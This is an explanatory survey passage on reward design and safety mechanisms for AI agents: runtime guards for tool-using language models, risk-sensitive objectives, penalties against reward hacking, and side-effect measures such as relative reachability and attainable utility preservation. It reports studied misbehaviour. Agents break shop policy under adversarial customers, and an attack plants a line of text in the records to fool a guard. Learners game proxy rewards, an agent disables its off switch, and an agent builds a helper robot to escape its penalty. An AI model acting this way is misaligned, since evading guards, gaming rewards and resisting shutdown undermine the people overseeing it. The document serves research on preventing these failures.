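Stronger models also broke rules. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 violated the shop's policy in 7% of ordinary runs and 76% of runs where a simulated customer tried to get something forbidden. For GPT-5, the rates were 8% and 29%. Agent-C reduced all four rates to zero, and both models completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks with it.

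The zeros follow almost directly from the design, because Agent-C lets through only calls that satisfy its formal rules. They confirm that the enforcement works, but are weak evidence that the rules capture everything the shop wants. The results on harmful actions are more informative, because Kamath and colleagues made a separate list of these for each adversarial scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the shop runs without a guard and in none with Agent-C, although there were only 17 such scenarios.

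Some of the shop's rules require the customer's consent. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records this consent, but the agent itself calls the tool. If the agent mistakenly records that the customer has agreed, the rule still counts as satisfied, much as the courier could collect its reward after a false badge reading.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they applied temporal rules to recorded runs from existing security tests. Their five general rules required approval before risky actions such as deleting data or sending money. On recordings of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action. In banking tasks, where legitimate users often move money, the rules flagged 79.2%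 of harmless runs.

More specific rules, such as checking where a payee's details came from, were better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary use. But an attacker could defeat a simple version of this check by planting one line of text in the record. That line hid 94% to 99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying each piece of information to the lookup that produced it, so the guard no longer relied on text an attacker could write.

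Someone also has to write the rules correctly. When Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules for the household robot, it turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. Another of its rules did not treat heating a kettle full of wine as dangerous. *Tether* (2026) addresses such errors by having a computer check a proof that a policy keeps certain properties over every possible sequence of permitted actions, though people still have to choose those properties, such as never passing secret data to the agent.

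Other requirements don't fit the format. According to *SoK* (2026), basic past-time temporal logic can't express a limit on the error rate over the last hundred decisions because it has no arithmetic. *MENTOR* (2026), another shield for language-model agents, covers tool calls but not the text that the agent writes. A guard of this kind can stop an agent from opening a confidential file, but if the agent has already read the file for a legitimate reason, the guard can't stop it from repeating the contents in a reply.

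## Risk, worst cases and other objectives that are not sums

A shield can keep the courier out of a room, but it doesn't help decide whether a gamble is worth taking or how to weigh competing aims. Skalse and Abate prove limits on how well a per-step reward can express such decisions. Their first theorem covers combinations of several rewards, their second covers attitudes to risk, and their third covers modal tasks.

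### Combining several rewards

Suppose the office has separate per-step rewards for speed, for leaving the vase intact and for keeping the corridors clear. A rule for combining them looks at each policy's expected return under every reward and then ranks the policies. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single per-step reward produces the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too:

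R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

A per-step reward therefore can't reproduce a rule that differs from every weighted sum. This excludes several natural rules, except in special cases:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single per-step reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (lexicographic) priority | By the first reward, with each later reward only breaking ties | Any two rewards rank policies identically or in reverse, or one of them is indifferent between all policies |
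| Best worst case | By whichever reward gives the policy its lowest expected return | The same reward is lowest for every policy |
| Thresholds met | By how many rewards reach a set level | Every policy meets the same thresholds |
| One threshold first | By the first reward until it reaches a set level, then by the second | The two rewards rank policies identically, or all policies are on the same side of the threshold |

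A weighted sum can't fully imitate a strict priority, however large the weight, if the risks can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the office puts the vase first and speed second, and sets a penalty of a million points for breaking the vase. One courier always takes the long route, which wastes a move. Another wastes no moves but takes the short route once in a million runs. Its risk of breaking the vase is one in ten million, so its expected penalty is 0.1 points, which is less than the penalty for the wasted move. The second courier therefore does better on the weighted sum, even though the strict priority ranks it below the first. With a larger penalty, the same thing would still happen at a smaller risk.

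Maximizing the worst case also can't be written as maximizing a weighted sum of rewards, but for a different reason. Suppose one policy earns 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second, and another earns 0 and 10. Tossing a coin to choose between them earns 5 on average under each reward, so its worst case is 5, while each policy's worst case is 0. But under any weighted sum of the two rewards, the coin toss scores halfway between the two policies, so it can never beat both.

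Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group of people. Harsanyi also concluded that, under certain conditions, the combination must be a weighted sum.

### Risk aversion and past earnings

The second theorem concerns two per-step rewards whose returns, G₁ and G₂, put all conceivable trajectories in the same order. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, then

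G₁ = b × G₂ + a

for some number a and some positive number b. A designer can shift or scale a return, but can't bend it into a curve. Economists usually model risk aversion with just such a curve, one that flattens out as the total grows, so that a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. Skalse and Abate show that the standard choices, including logarithms, square roots and exponential curves, can't be the return of any per-step reward.

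The earlier choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0 shows why. For an agent that maximises the expected square root of its total reward, without discounting, the better option depends on past earnings:

| Already earned | Take the sure 5 | Gamble on 11 or 0 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | (√11 + √0) / 2 ≈ 1.66 | Sure 5 |
| 100 | √105 ≈ 10.25 | (√111 + √100) / 2 ≈ 10.27 | Gamble |

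The state is the same in both rows, but the best action differs. The best action changes when the agent has earned a little over 10 points. A per-step reward can't depend on those earnings unless the state records them.

If it does, the designer can use Bowling and colleagues' difference construction and set the reward at each step to the change in the square root.

This form of caution fades as the agent succeeds, which is a drawback for safety. An agent that has earned a great deal will accept almost any gamble with a better average. With an exponential curve and no discounting, past earnings multiply the score of every option by the same factor, so the agent stays equally cautious throughout.

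Skalse and Abate note an exception to their theorem. In a tree-shaped environment, where no two paths lead to the same state, each state determines the history, so a reward at the end of each path can produce any curve. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward would not have the same effect in a different environment.

### The average of the worst runs

Another way to express caution is to judge a policy by its bad runs. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as average value at risk, is the average return over the worst fraction q of runs. It equals the ordinary expected return when q is 1 and approaches the worst possible return as q approaches 0.

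With a fine of 30 for breaking the vase, the courier's short route returns 14 nine times out of ten and −16 otherwise, while its long route always returns 10:

| Runs counted | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 10 |
| Worst 75% | 10 | 10 |
| Worst 20% | −1 | 10 |
| The worst possible | −16 | 10 |

A courier that maximises CVaR takes the long route whenever q is below 75%. Value at risk is a simpler measure, equal to the return at the boundary of the worst share. For the worst 20%, that return is 14 on the short route, because only 10% of runs break the vase. A courier that maximises value at risk therefore takes the short route, however large the fine.

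CVaR looks hard to optimise, since which runs count as the worst depends on the policy itself. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, get around this with a known formula. They work with costs, but for a return G it becomes

CVaR = max over b of [b − (average amount by which G falls short of b) / q]

On the short route, with q = 0.2, the best b is 14. A run that breaks the vase falls 30 short of b, so the average shortfall over all runs is 3 and the formula gives 14 − 3/0.2 = −1, as in the table.

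For any fixed target b, the agent minimises its average shortfall. This is an ordinary decision problem if the state includes the remaining target, which changes from b to (b − r)/γ after a reward r. Bäuerle and Ott prove that the agent needs no other information about its history. The designer solves the problem for different starting values of b and keeps the best result.

They tested the method on a gambler who starts with 5 units of money and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. Staking everything each time gives the highest average, but it leaves the gambler with nothing about two times out of three and with 160 otherwise. It was still the best policy when the goal was to maximize the average over the worst 88% of outcomes. For the worst 2.5%, the best policy was never to bet. The policy designed for the worst 34% averaged 8.19 over those outcomes,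 compared with 0 for staking everything and 5 for never betting.

The method takes a lot of computation, because each value of b requires solving a whole decision problem, and the function of b may have several peaks. Adding a running total to the state is nevertheless an old and widely used idea. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces it back to at least 1977. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) used an enlarged state to optimise value at risk, and *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) tracked accumulated cost in the same way to study how much data risk-averse agents need.

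CVaR cannot replace a prohibition, because it gives a bad outcome at most 1/q times its normal weight, which is five times if q is 0.2. If the short route broke the vase only once in a million runs, the route's CVaR would be about 13.9999, and the courier would still take it.

### Plans that an agent later rejects

CVaR can also make an agent disagree with its earlier plans. Suppose an agent maximises its average reward over the worst half of outcomes. It has an even chance of a good day, which gives a reward of 100, or a bad day, when it must choose between the sure 5 and the gamble on 11 or 0.

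In the morning, before the agent knows whether the day will be good or bad, the worst half of the possibilities consists of exactly the bad days. Gambling on those days averages 5.5 and the sure option gives 5, so the best plan is to gamble if the day is bad. But if a bad day comes and the agent applies the same criterion to the outcomes still possible, the worst half of the gamble is an outcome of 0, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the 5.

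This is called time inconsistency, because the plan that is best at the start is no longer best when it is time to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. An agent that foresees the change has a reason to limit its own later choices. In the morning, this agent would give up nearly half a point to make sure that it gambles later, for instance by removing the sure option. That option would then be unavailable to anyone who wanted the agent to act more cautiously on a bad day.

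The inconsistency appears when an agent recalculates the worst half of its possible outcomes from the present moment and leaves out those it has already avoided. Dependence on the past doesn't cause the inconsistency by itself. The square-root agent also chooses differently after earning 100 points, but it planned to do so from the start.

Bäuerle and Ott's running target lets an agent keep to its plan. In the example, a suitable target is 11. On a bad day, the sure 5 falls 6 short of the target and the gamble falls 5.5 short on average, so an agent that keeps its target still gambles, as planned. However, it is no longer averaging over the worst half of the outcomes still possible, and an onlooker who sees only the bad day may think it reckless.

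Another solution is to apply the risk measure again at every step, to that step's reward plus the value of what follows. The survey *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria* covers a family of risk measures, including CVaR, that researchers apply this way. In the example, the agent would plan to take the sure 5 and then do so. Over many steps, though, the caution builds up. If an agent faces ten coin tosses and considers only the worse half of the outcomes at each one, it values the whole sequence as if it will lose all ten, an outcome with a chance of about one in a thousand.

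### Goals with different discount factors

Time inconsistency can arise without any risk at all. The weighted sum in Skalse and Abate's first theorem assumes that every reward has the same discount factor. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what can happen otherwise, using an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

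| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan, because each day it follows the plan that looks best at the time.

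Pitis proves that this isn't just a bad choice of weights. The theorem requires the combined preferences to meet these conditions:

- They satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- They are dynamically consistent, so that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's.
- They are indifferent between two options whenever every individual goal is.
- They are defined for every possible set of goals, and every goal has some influence.

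No combination meets all of these conditions if the goals can have different discount factors and the combined preferences can't depend on history. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combination must be a weighted sum. Pitis then considers options that are equally good for the first goal. Only the second goal distinguishes between them, so the combination must discount the future as the second goal does. By the same argument with the goals swapped, it must also discount as the first goal does, which is impossible if the two rates differ.

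The conflict disappears if the weights can change over time. Each goal's weight must shrink by its own discount factor at every step. After one day, the weights of 1 and 1 become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing once more is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts working. The state needs only one extra number per goal. If the discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on elapsed time.

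An agent that is consistent in this way stays bound by its first day's preferences, which is a serious drawback if the goals belong to people, whose preferences change. Pitis therefore proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which gradually replaces the inherited weights with current ones. In a variant of the example, over the first ten days, the agent comes to value occasional play. If the weights are replaced slowly, it plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this is worth 3.198, almost as much as the 3.200 from following the original plan forever.

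The impossibility depends on accepting all the conditions. For example, someone who thinks there is one correct discount rate can apply it to every goal, and an ordinary weighted sum then works.

### Objectives on the occupancy measure

The ordinary expected return is a sum of a policy's occupancies, weighted by the rewards. Convex reinforcement learning replaces this sum with a curved function of the occupancy measure. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) lists several familiar problems of this type. They include constrained decision processes, imitating an expert by minimising the distance between the agent's occupancy measure and the expert's, and exploring by spreading the agent's visits as evenly as possible.

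They prove that no fixed per-step reward is enough for all such objectives. Every fixed reward has an optimal policy with no randomness, but spreading visits evenly sometimes requires random choices.

A changing reward can handle such objectives, however. Zahavy and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms. One sets the rewards, and the other, a standard learning algorithm, looks for the best policy under them. For exploration, the reward for a state is −log(d) − 1, where d is the share of time the policies so far have spent there. If they have spent 90% of their time in one room and 10% in another, the rewards are about −0.9 and 1.3, so the next policy favours the neglected room. Under suitable conditions, the average of the policies' occupancy measures approaches the best one, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

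These objectives still can't express everything about a history, because an occupancy measure records how often things happen but not in what order.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers can use the occupancy measure to limit reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward it was given but does badly at what its designers wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a trusted base policy, such as normal human driving. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on that proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

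In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive the way people do. An agent that maximised average speed learned to block the motorway's slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars trying to join it waited indefinitely. High average speed no longer meant short journeys, because the agent was driving in a way that people hardly ever do.

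Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy's occupancy measure. If r is the correlation between the two rewards, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new occupancy measure departs from the base policy's, and it grows rapidly when the agent often visits situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may fall.

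Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but it compares the probabilities of actions and usually relies on a milder measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancies when a chatbot gives a single reply, but the two can differ greatly over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a controller that gave slightly less insulin each time acted much like the base policy, but its patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide a bound like theirs in general.

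They tested both kinds of penalty in five environments, with proxies that left out something important. The proxy for diabetes treatment put the price of insulin first, and the one for managing a pandemic ignored political costs. In a small tomato garden, the proxy rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appeared to be watered. For the chatbot, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. These are the median true rewards over five training runs, where higher is better:

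| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

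Training on the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy every time. The occupancy penalty prevented this in all five environments. It achieved most of the possible improvement in diabetes treatment, but little of it in the pandemic environment, because it kept the agent close to a mediocre base policy.

The table probably overstates how well both penalties work, because it gives results for the best penalty strength, judged by the true reward. A designer who needs a proxy doesn't know the true reward, so they couldn't choose the strength this way. The theorem suggests what strength to use, but only if the designer can estimate the correlation. It also gives no guarantee for an agent that enters situations the base policy never reaches, even if those situations are good.

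### Averages over many runs and the single run

An occupancy measure is an average over all the runs a policy might produce, so it can hide bad runs, just as a limit on average cost can. Suppose an agent should divide its time evenly between two rooms. A policy that picks a room at random and stays there does this on average, but spends every run entirely in one room. Similarly, suppose a trusted controller leaves each diabetes patient with high glucose 10% of the time. A controller that leaves one patient in ten with high glucose permanently would visit the same states equally often, so a penalty that compares only how often states are visited wouldn't distinguish between the two.

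With the ordinary expected return, the policy with the best average occupancy also has the best average score per run, because adding and averaging can happen in either order. With a curved function, the order matters, so these can be different policies. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much an agent can lose by optimising the average over infinitely many runs when only n runs will count. The bound is proportional to 1/√n, so it is largest for a single run. The paper gives the example of a robot that learns in a simulator and then has one attempt in the real world, where it could behave unsafely.

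Experiments on three small test problems compared policies that were optimal for infinitely many runs with policies that were optimal for a single run. They covered exploration, imitation and a CVaR objective in which the agent divided its time between safe and risky investments. In all three, the policy optimized for infinitely many runs sometimes produced poor runs. The single-run policy did better because its actions depended on what had already happened in the run. In the exploration problem, it visited the states equally often in every run.

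That memory makes the problem much harder. Mutti and colleagues put the whole history into the state, so the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) replace the history with a running record of discounted visits and prove that an agent loses nothing by relying on it. But they prove that finding the best policy for one run is NP-hard, even for smooth convex objectives, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

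At each step, Santos and colleagues' method simulates thousands of possible continuations from the agent's current position and picks the most promising action, rather than working out a complete policy in advance. In eight of nine tests it beat the policy designed for infinitely many runs, and in the other it roughly tied. When imitating an expert on a simulated frozen lake, for example, it reduced the average mismatch in a single run from 0.05 to 0.02. Santos and colleagues note that the method needs a simulator, and that the record of visits may become too large to be practical in environments with many states and actions.

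## Penalties for side effects and lost options

An occupancy measure alone can't show whether an agent obeyed a modal instruction, such as "always be able to return to the start", because it records only what the agent did. Skalse and Abate handle such instructions with a modal reward, R◇(s, a, τ), which depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition function τ. In a simple case, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can't return to the start.

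Their third theorem shows that in any single environment, an ordinary per-step reward can match a modal one. The designer computes R◇(s, a, τ) for every state and action and uses the results as a fixed reward. But no single per-step reward matches the modal reward in every environment, unless the modal reward ranks policies as some ordinary reward does whatever τ is. Suppose two office floors have the same layout, but on one of them a door locks behind the robot. The modal reward penalises going through that door but not the matching door on the other floor, so no fixed reward for going through the door is right on both floors.

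Skalse and Abate argue that matching one environment at a time isn't enough, because someone would have to list by hand every state from which the agent can still return to the start. Methods for avoiding side effects leave this to the agent, which learns how its environment works and calculates the penalty itself.

### Relative reachability and the courier's vase

The simplest such penalty penalizes the agent for making its starting state unreachable. It fails when the task itself can't be undone. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette receives the full penalty when it breaks the first egg, so it receives no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

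Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count how much the agent has lost. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps from x to y. With γ = 1, this is the best possible chance of ever getting to y. The penalty compares the agent's state s with a baseline state b, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

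d(s; b) = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The agent's total reward is its task reward minus β × d, where β sets how much the penalty matters.

For the courier, suppose the office has 20 squares, and the state records the robot's square, whether it has delivered the parcel and whether the vase is standing. That makes 80 states. With γ = 1, all 80 are reachable at the start. A delivery rules out the 40 states with the parcel still in hand, and a broken vase rules out half of whatever is left. If the robot pays the penalty once, at the end of the run, and standing still earns nothing, the figures are:

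| How the run ends | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Penalty for losing the start | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot never leaves the mailroom | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery by the long route, vase intact | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Delivery by the short route, vase broken | 20 | 0.75 | 1 | 14 |

The penalty for losing the ability to return to the starting state is the same for both deliveries, so it doesn't discourage breaking the vase. Relative reachability penalizes the two deliveries differently. If the short route always broke the vase, the long route would be best for any β between 16 and 20. Below 16 the robot would take the short route, and above 20 it would stay in the mailroom.

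The short route breaks the vase one time in ten, so its expected penalty is 0.525. The long route then beats it only if β is above 160, but the robot stops making deliveries once β passes about 27, so no value of β makes it deliver by the long route. This happens because the measure treats the delivered parcel as a bigger loss than the broken vase.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. If only the 40 states with the parcel delivered count, delivering the parcel loses none of them and breaking the vase loses half. The robot then takes the long way round for any β above 80. That amounts to a fine of more than 40 points for the vase, the same threshold as when the office set the fine by hand. The weights leave the designer with less to specify, but someone still has to supply them.

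### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent extra reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which it never tries to maximise. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most it could expect to earn under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s. The penalty is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

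Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Dividing by the scale makes λ mean roughly the same thing in different environments. Relative reachability is close to a special case of this penalty that has one auxiliary goal for each state and counts only losses.

AUP also penalizes gains in an agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. An agent that is about to be switched off can greatly increase this ability by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that action. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can discourage useful changes.

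AUP relies on the assumption that many goals depend on the same conditions. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

### Future tasks

In a third method, the agent earns a bonus for what it could still do afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else from the agent later, in the same place. Each possible future task is to reach some goal state, and all are equally likely. The bonus at a state is

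β × D × average over tasks of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps to the task's goal (γᴺ is itself an average if chance is involved), and D is 1 at the end of the run and 1 − γ before it. An agent that has broken the vase can't earn anything for a task that needs the vase.

The bonus can reward the agent for preventing changes that would happen without it. Suppose a plate of food will be eaten unless the agent intervenes. Once the food is eaten, tasks that involve it become impossible, so the agent gains by taking the plate away. In a two-state example with γ = 0.99, Krakovna and colleagues find that the agent interferes unless tasks that need the changed state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the original one.

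Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is to add an imaginary reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. The bonus for each future task becomes γ raised to the number of steps the slower of the two agents needs to reach the goal. With γ = 0.9, if the real agent is 3 steps away and the reference agent is 5, the bonus is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the reference agent can't reach the goal at all, the task adds no bonus, so the real agent has no reason to save the food. In a deterministic environment, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability, and they prove that it never rewards interference.

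The proof does not hold when events are random. If a visitor knocks over the vase on one day in ten, the agent should let it fall on exactly those days, which requires comparing its behaviour with what would have happened that day without the agent. This comparison is possible in a simulator, which can replay the same random events, but not in a real office.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applied a related idea to a robot that rearranges blocks. A short-sighted planner put a spare block in the blue region, where it was in the way of the next job. A planner that counted the expected effort of future jobs did a little extra work to put the block somewhere harmless.

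### The choice of baseline

All these penalties need something to compare the agent's situation with, and each of the usual choices has its own fault:

| Baseline | Does the penalty depend on history? | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Only if the starting state varies | Blocks changes the agent didn't cause | Takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| Doing nothing since the start | Yes | Undoes the agent's own good work | Rescues a vase from the belt, collects the reward and puts it back |
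| Doing nothing for one step | No | Misses delayed effects | Drops a vase from a tall building and pays nothing when it lands |

The middle option requires the agent to know what the world would look like by now without the agent, which depends on how long the run has lasted and everything else that has happened meanwhile. If the agent can simulate this second world and add it to the state, the penalty is per-step again, much as with a reward machine's memory. The one-step baseline needs only the latest state and action, but its penalty is still modal because the agent can't calculate it without knowing τ.

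The delay problem can be large. Suppose that an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, γ is 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. Disabling it now has a value of 250. Waiting a step has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable it in the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the difference in value between staying on and shutting down is about 250.

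Turner and colleagues deal with this by simulating several steps of inaction after each option and comparing the results. This accounts for the falling vase, but it can still leave an agent with no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. In an example from the future-tasks paper, an agent has to open its front door to go to the shop, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

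Krakovna and colleagues recommended the one-step baseline in 2018, mainly because it stops agents from undoing their own work. By 2020 they preferred a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start, because undoing its own work is sometimes desirable, as when it shuts a door it opened. The task reward then has to specify which changes should last, for example by rewarding the agent for every step on which the rescued vase is intact and not just for the rescue. This seems a fair way to divide the work between the penalty and the task reward, but it returns some of that work to the designer.

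"Doing nothing" may be a bad default. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so a penalty measured against that outcome would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an alternative that Kosoy proposed in 2021 for judging performance, which compares the agent with one that always hands the decision to a human.

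### Gridworlds and SafeLife

The early tests used tiny grids, each built to expose one fault. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines with three ways of measuring the difference from the baseline. Penalising only the loss of the baseline state failed whenever the agent had to push a box out of its way, because the penalty was no larger for pushing the box into a corner than for pushing it aside. With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both made the agent take the sushi. With the one-step baseline, both did well on the sushi, vase and box tests. They chose each β by the agent's score on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, but a real designer wouldn't have that measure.

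Turner and colleagues tested agents in five grids, including one with an off switch. An ordinary learner behaved well in two grids, and relative reachability with its original settings did so in three. AUP passed all five when it could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model, but a version without a model disabled the off switch. Turner and colleagues attributed AUP's advantage to its baseline and to penalizing gains as well as losses, and expected relative reachability to do as well with the same choices. The choice of auxiliary goals mattered surprisingly little. They were random, and five were enough in the grid with a crate.

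In the future-tasks experiments, the exact method with a reference agent avoided both interference and side effects wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural-network approximation ran on that puzzle and left an average of 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus. Here β was set to the highest value that still let the agent do its task, which can be found without knowing the true objective.

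Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but the reward ignores fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments like this one.

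Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, took up the challenge with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it observed into one number. That number, which had no intended meaning, became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal and trained on the real task with the AUP penalty. These are the results compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

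| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

An agent with a cruder penalty on every changed cell earned less reward than an AUP agent in the three static tasks. The cruder penalty prevented more damage than AUP in two of them, and both penalties did well in the third, which had few green cells. In the fourth task, where the world changes by itself, the agent with the cruder penalty usually wandered about and earned nothing.

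Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used in training, eight at a time. When they trained on more levels, side effects tended to increase, although AUP still did less damage than the ordinary agent even at its worst setting. A much larger penalty made the agent stop moving. The penalty shapes only what the agent eventually learns, so the agent can still do serious damage during training.

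### Later tests, including language models

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the one-step baseline but penalises only changes for the worse. This brings back the problem that AUP's penalty for gains was meant to solve.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents, for which nobody can calculate the Q-values. It replaces these with scores from five smaller models, each of which rates actions on one concern, such as honesty or harm. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The penalty's weight, λ, rises after a violation and falls otherwise, so that the long-run violation rate settles at or below a target the user picks.

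Overman and Bayati tested this on a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices, with ten runs of 100 steps. Without a penalty, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% and the average reward was 54.0. With a target rate of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5, so the added caution does not seem to have reduced the reward. With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2%, but the reward dropped to 39.5, not much above the 35.0 from always taking the baseline action. The method requires feedback after each step on whether a violation occurred, and Overman and Bayati warn that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. Unlike AUP, the method also ignores what an action makes possible later, unless an overseer happens to consider it.

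Another approach is to declare in advance which actions can't be undone. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels every tool in a simulated office by its effect. Deleting an event or sending an email counts as destructive, so the agent must propose it and wait for the user's confirmation. Before further training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends on one test set. Trained models learned to ask first with familiar tools but did so much less with new ones, apparently because they had tied the habit to the tools' names. Labels take much less computation than calculating reachability, but they only work when the harm comes from single calls that someone has labelled correctly.

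### Helpers, auxiliary goals and other people's options

*Subagents and impact measures*, a series of posts by Stuart Armstrong from around 2020, analyses how an agent might escape the penalty by building a helper. AUP measures what the agent itself can do. If the courier builds a second robot with the same task but no penalty, the courier can then stand still forever without being penalised while the second robot acts without restriction. The helper can even restrict the courier just enough to keep the courier's abilities at their baseline level. The series' *Appendix* on how a helper could become powerful adds that this also works when the baseline is doing nothing since the start.

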